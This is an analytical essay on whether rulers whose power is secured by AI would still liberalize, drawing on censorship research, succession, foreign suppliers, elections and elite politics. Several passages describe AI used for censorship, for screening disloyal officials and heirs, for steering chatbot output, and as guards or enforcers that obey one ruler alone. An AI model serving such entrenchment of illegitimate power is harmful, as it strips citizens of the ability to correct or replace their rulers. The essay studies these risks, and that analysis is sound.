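### What frightened people do not write

Dictators want both to silence their opponents and to know what people think, and these aims conflict. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, uses this old problem to explain an experiment by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a Chinese company's model for detecting politically sensitive material. He then examined how well AI could learn to censor from such data.

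Yang reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI did worse as repression increased, and worst in political crises. Frightened people avoid the statements that a censor needs to recognize, but some make them when a crisis comes. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, because those posts had the same gaps. Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which China did not censor, made the system significantly more accurate. Farrell concludes that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for good information, though he notes that people abroad talk differently. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), foreign data can only partly fill the gap, and users keep inventing new puns and euphemisms.

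Yang's finding may matter less for newer systems. A language model trained on uncensored text from around the world can probably recognize a subversive opinion even if nobody on Weibo dares to post one. Censorship also does not seem to have crippled Chinese models for other purposes. Jennifer Pan, a political scientist at Stanford, told Truex that they perform very well in many fields, although the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek once deleted her conversation about visiting the Great Wall because Mao Zedong had come up. But a model that can recognize a forbidden opinion still cannot determine how many people would express it if they were free to.

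The need for information gives even a well-protected ruler some reason to loosen his controls. Farrell mentions that dictatorships run opinion polls that only officials may read, and set up petition systems. A ruler could also allow a little more criticism to find out what is going wrong, but that would be a controlled opening at most. The need might weaken as he became more secure, because the main danger of not knowing what people think is a surprise revolt, which matters less to someone who is sure to survive it. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 with poor information about public opinion.

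### Ageing and succession

Scholars disagree about how much ageing limits dictators. Caplan thinks succession was by far the greatest source of change in Soviet and Chinese communism. Finnveden and colleagues cite a contrasting analysis by Anders Sandberg, who calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

Sandberg's four-year figure is probably so low because coups, revolts and other events have removed most dictators before old age did. If AI prevented those events, far more rulers would stay in power until they died, and a cure for ageing would add much more than four years to their rule.

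Without such a cure, succession would probably become the best remaining chance of reform. Treisman found that richer undemocratic countries tend to become freer after a leader leaves power, and an AI-secured regime might well be rich. A successor who wanted reform would be in a stronger position than Gorbachev was, because ministers like those who tried to overthrow him in 1991 would have no troops to command. But a successor who wanted a harsher dictatorship would meet just as little resistance.

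The old ruler could make a reformer less likely to inherit. Software that detects disloyal officials could also screen possible heirs, making it harder for someone like Juan Carlos or Gorbachev to hide his ambitions for years. The ruler could also leave behind an AI system that enforced his wishes, much like MacAskill's constitution. Franco counted on Admiral Carrero Blanco to hold Juan Carlos to his oath, but a bomb in Madrid killed the admiral. An AI system with copies in several places would be harder to destroy, and a reformer could not lobby it as Suárez lobbied members of the Cortes before their vote.

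### Rivals and suppliers

A secure ruler of a single country would still have foreign rivals. Finnveden and colleagues mention that Japan had almost completely suppressed the use of guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853, after which the government took them up again. A dictatorship that fell behind its neighbours in AI would similarly have to change something, but it might not have to become freer, since Chinese companies have built strong models under censorship.

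Loans, trade and arms sales gave foreign governments some influence over South Africa and Taiwan. A largely automated economy might be able to do without many kinds of trade, but it would still need chips, data centres and models. Gunitsky points out that most autocracies cannot build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the Emirates' giant new data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

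A supplier could therefore threaten an AI-secured ruler much more seriously than the banks threatened Botha, who could at least freeze his repayments. It could use the threat to demand the release of prisoners or a free election. Or it could ask for oil, military bases or votes at the United Nations, and leave the dictatorship alone. Washington tolerated the Kuomintang's methods for decades, until the murder of Henry Liu brought pressure from Congress.

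### Elections and forecasts

In Slater and Wong's theory, a ruling party concedes when it expects to win free elections but has seen signs that its best years are over. AI might well make a ruler more confident of winning. Molly Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Truex that people increasingly get their information from a few AI models, as they once did from a few television channels. A government that controls those models can influence what most people hear. Pan doubts that AI is as persuasive in real elections as in experiments, because parties compete for voters' attention. But there would be less competition in a country where the ruler controls the chatbots.

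A ruler secured by AI would have less reason to think his power had peaked. If he did not expect it to decline, he could put off free elections indefinitely, or hold elections on terms he was confident would keep him in office. An opposition that the country's main chatbot never mentioned would have a harder time than Chile's did in 1988, when it had fifteen minutes of television a night.

Most democratizations in Treisman's data followed a ruler's mistake. MacAskill expects advanced AI to predict events so much better that people would be far less likely to lose their influence by mistake. Rulers would then be unlikely to democratize by accident, as Pinochet did. Controlled openings might become more common, though, because reliable repression would make them less risky. An AI-secured ruler could probably free prisoners, relax censorship and admit a few opponents to parliament safely, since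 he could reverse all of it. He could liberalize with less risk than Gorbachev faced, but he would also have less reason to democratize.

In the next few years, AI may cause rulers to make mistakes rather than prevent them. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how officials adjust data to please their superiors while companies exaggerate how well their systems work. Because the output looks scientific, leaders "mistake measurement for knowledge". A ruler whose misleading data suggested that the public was content could call a vote as confidently as Pinochet agreed to one in 1980, with no better information.

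### Fear of revenge and the price of insiders' support

Rulers also hold on to power because they fear what will happen to them afterwards, and with good reason. Roh Tae-woo went to prison under a president he had helped into office, and British police arrested Pinochet. A ruler who was safe from revenge might concede more readily. He could retire with machines that guarded him and obeyed nobody else, or he and his opponents could agree on an amnesty and have an AI system enforce it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rival states could similarly design AI systems to uphold a compromise that neither side trusted the other to keep. Chile's amnesty lost much of its force when judges began to interpret it differently, but an AI system could keep to the original interpretation.

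This idea has two problems. Guards strong enough to protect a retired ruler from the state might also be strong enough to return him to power, and Myanmar's army used the forces it had kept to take back control of the government. And if AI could make promises binding, a ruler might not need to concede elections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the rich give the poor the vote because the poor do not trust the rich to keep promises to share their wealth. If an AI system guaranteed that the rich would share it, they could prevent a revolt and keep their power.

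A dictator also has to consider how his own supporters will react when he opens up. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, an interview published in July, Kaire (2026) says that human rights abuses increased in countries such as Mexico, Malaysia and Senegal after their dictatorships privatized state companies and opened up to trade. Many economists had expected these changes to weaken the dictatorships. Kaire says in one answer that about half of autocracies followed this pattern, and in another that most of those that liberalized did.

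Kaire argues that officers and party officials feared that a freer economy might strengthen businesspeople and opposition politicians. Where these insiders were powerful enough to threaten a coup, the leader reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents turned on opponents they had long tolerated to compensate their party for the reforms. Kaire also expected leaders to repress more if they risked an international trial, since they would do more to stay in power. That supports the idea that safety from revenge could make a ruler milder, but Kaire is writing about leaders under pressure to open their economies, which a ruler with AI might not feel.

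AI may also change who the insiders are. Kaire suspects that China's AI industry is producing a new elite that owes its success to Xi Jinping. Xi has put a close ally in charge of the commission overseeing science and technology, and the state has supported AI firms that follow his priorities while disciplining more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. If it went far enough, Xi would have less need to please the old elite, and on Kaire's theory one motive for repression would weaken. But insiders have restrained rulers as well as pushed them to be harsher. General Matthei, who led the air force, and the other commanders stopped Pinochet from cancelling the 1988 plebiscite result. An air force of drones might not have had a commander willing to oppose him.

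### Conviction

AI does little to remove a ruler's belief that dictatorship is wrong. That belief would matter more if AI secured his rule, because he would have fewer other reasons to reform and fewer colleagues able to stop him. A ruler whose machines obeyed him alone could reform without persuading anyone. Juan Carlos, by contrast, needed a prime minister who could win two thirds of Franco's parliament, and de Klerk had to persuade his members of parliament and then white voters.

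Such a reformer would also have to give up more than Gorbachev or de Klerk did. If he allowed a free election but still controlled the police and the army, the winners would govern only as long as he let them. So he would have to put the machines under the control of courts and elected politicians, and then trust them not to turn the machines on him or on one another.

Gorbachev and de Klerk both changed their minds well into their political careers, if their own accounts are right. MacAskill thinks people may eventually be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, so that a zealot could make his faith unshakeable. A ruler could do the same with his belief in his own rule, which would prevent a change of heart like de Klerk's. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may want to set up an institution whose goals they could not change later. A ruler who kept that freedom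 for himself could still decide to reform, but reform would depend on him alone.
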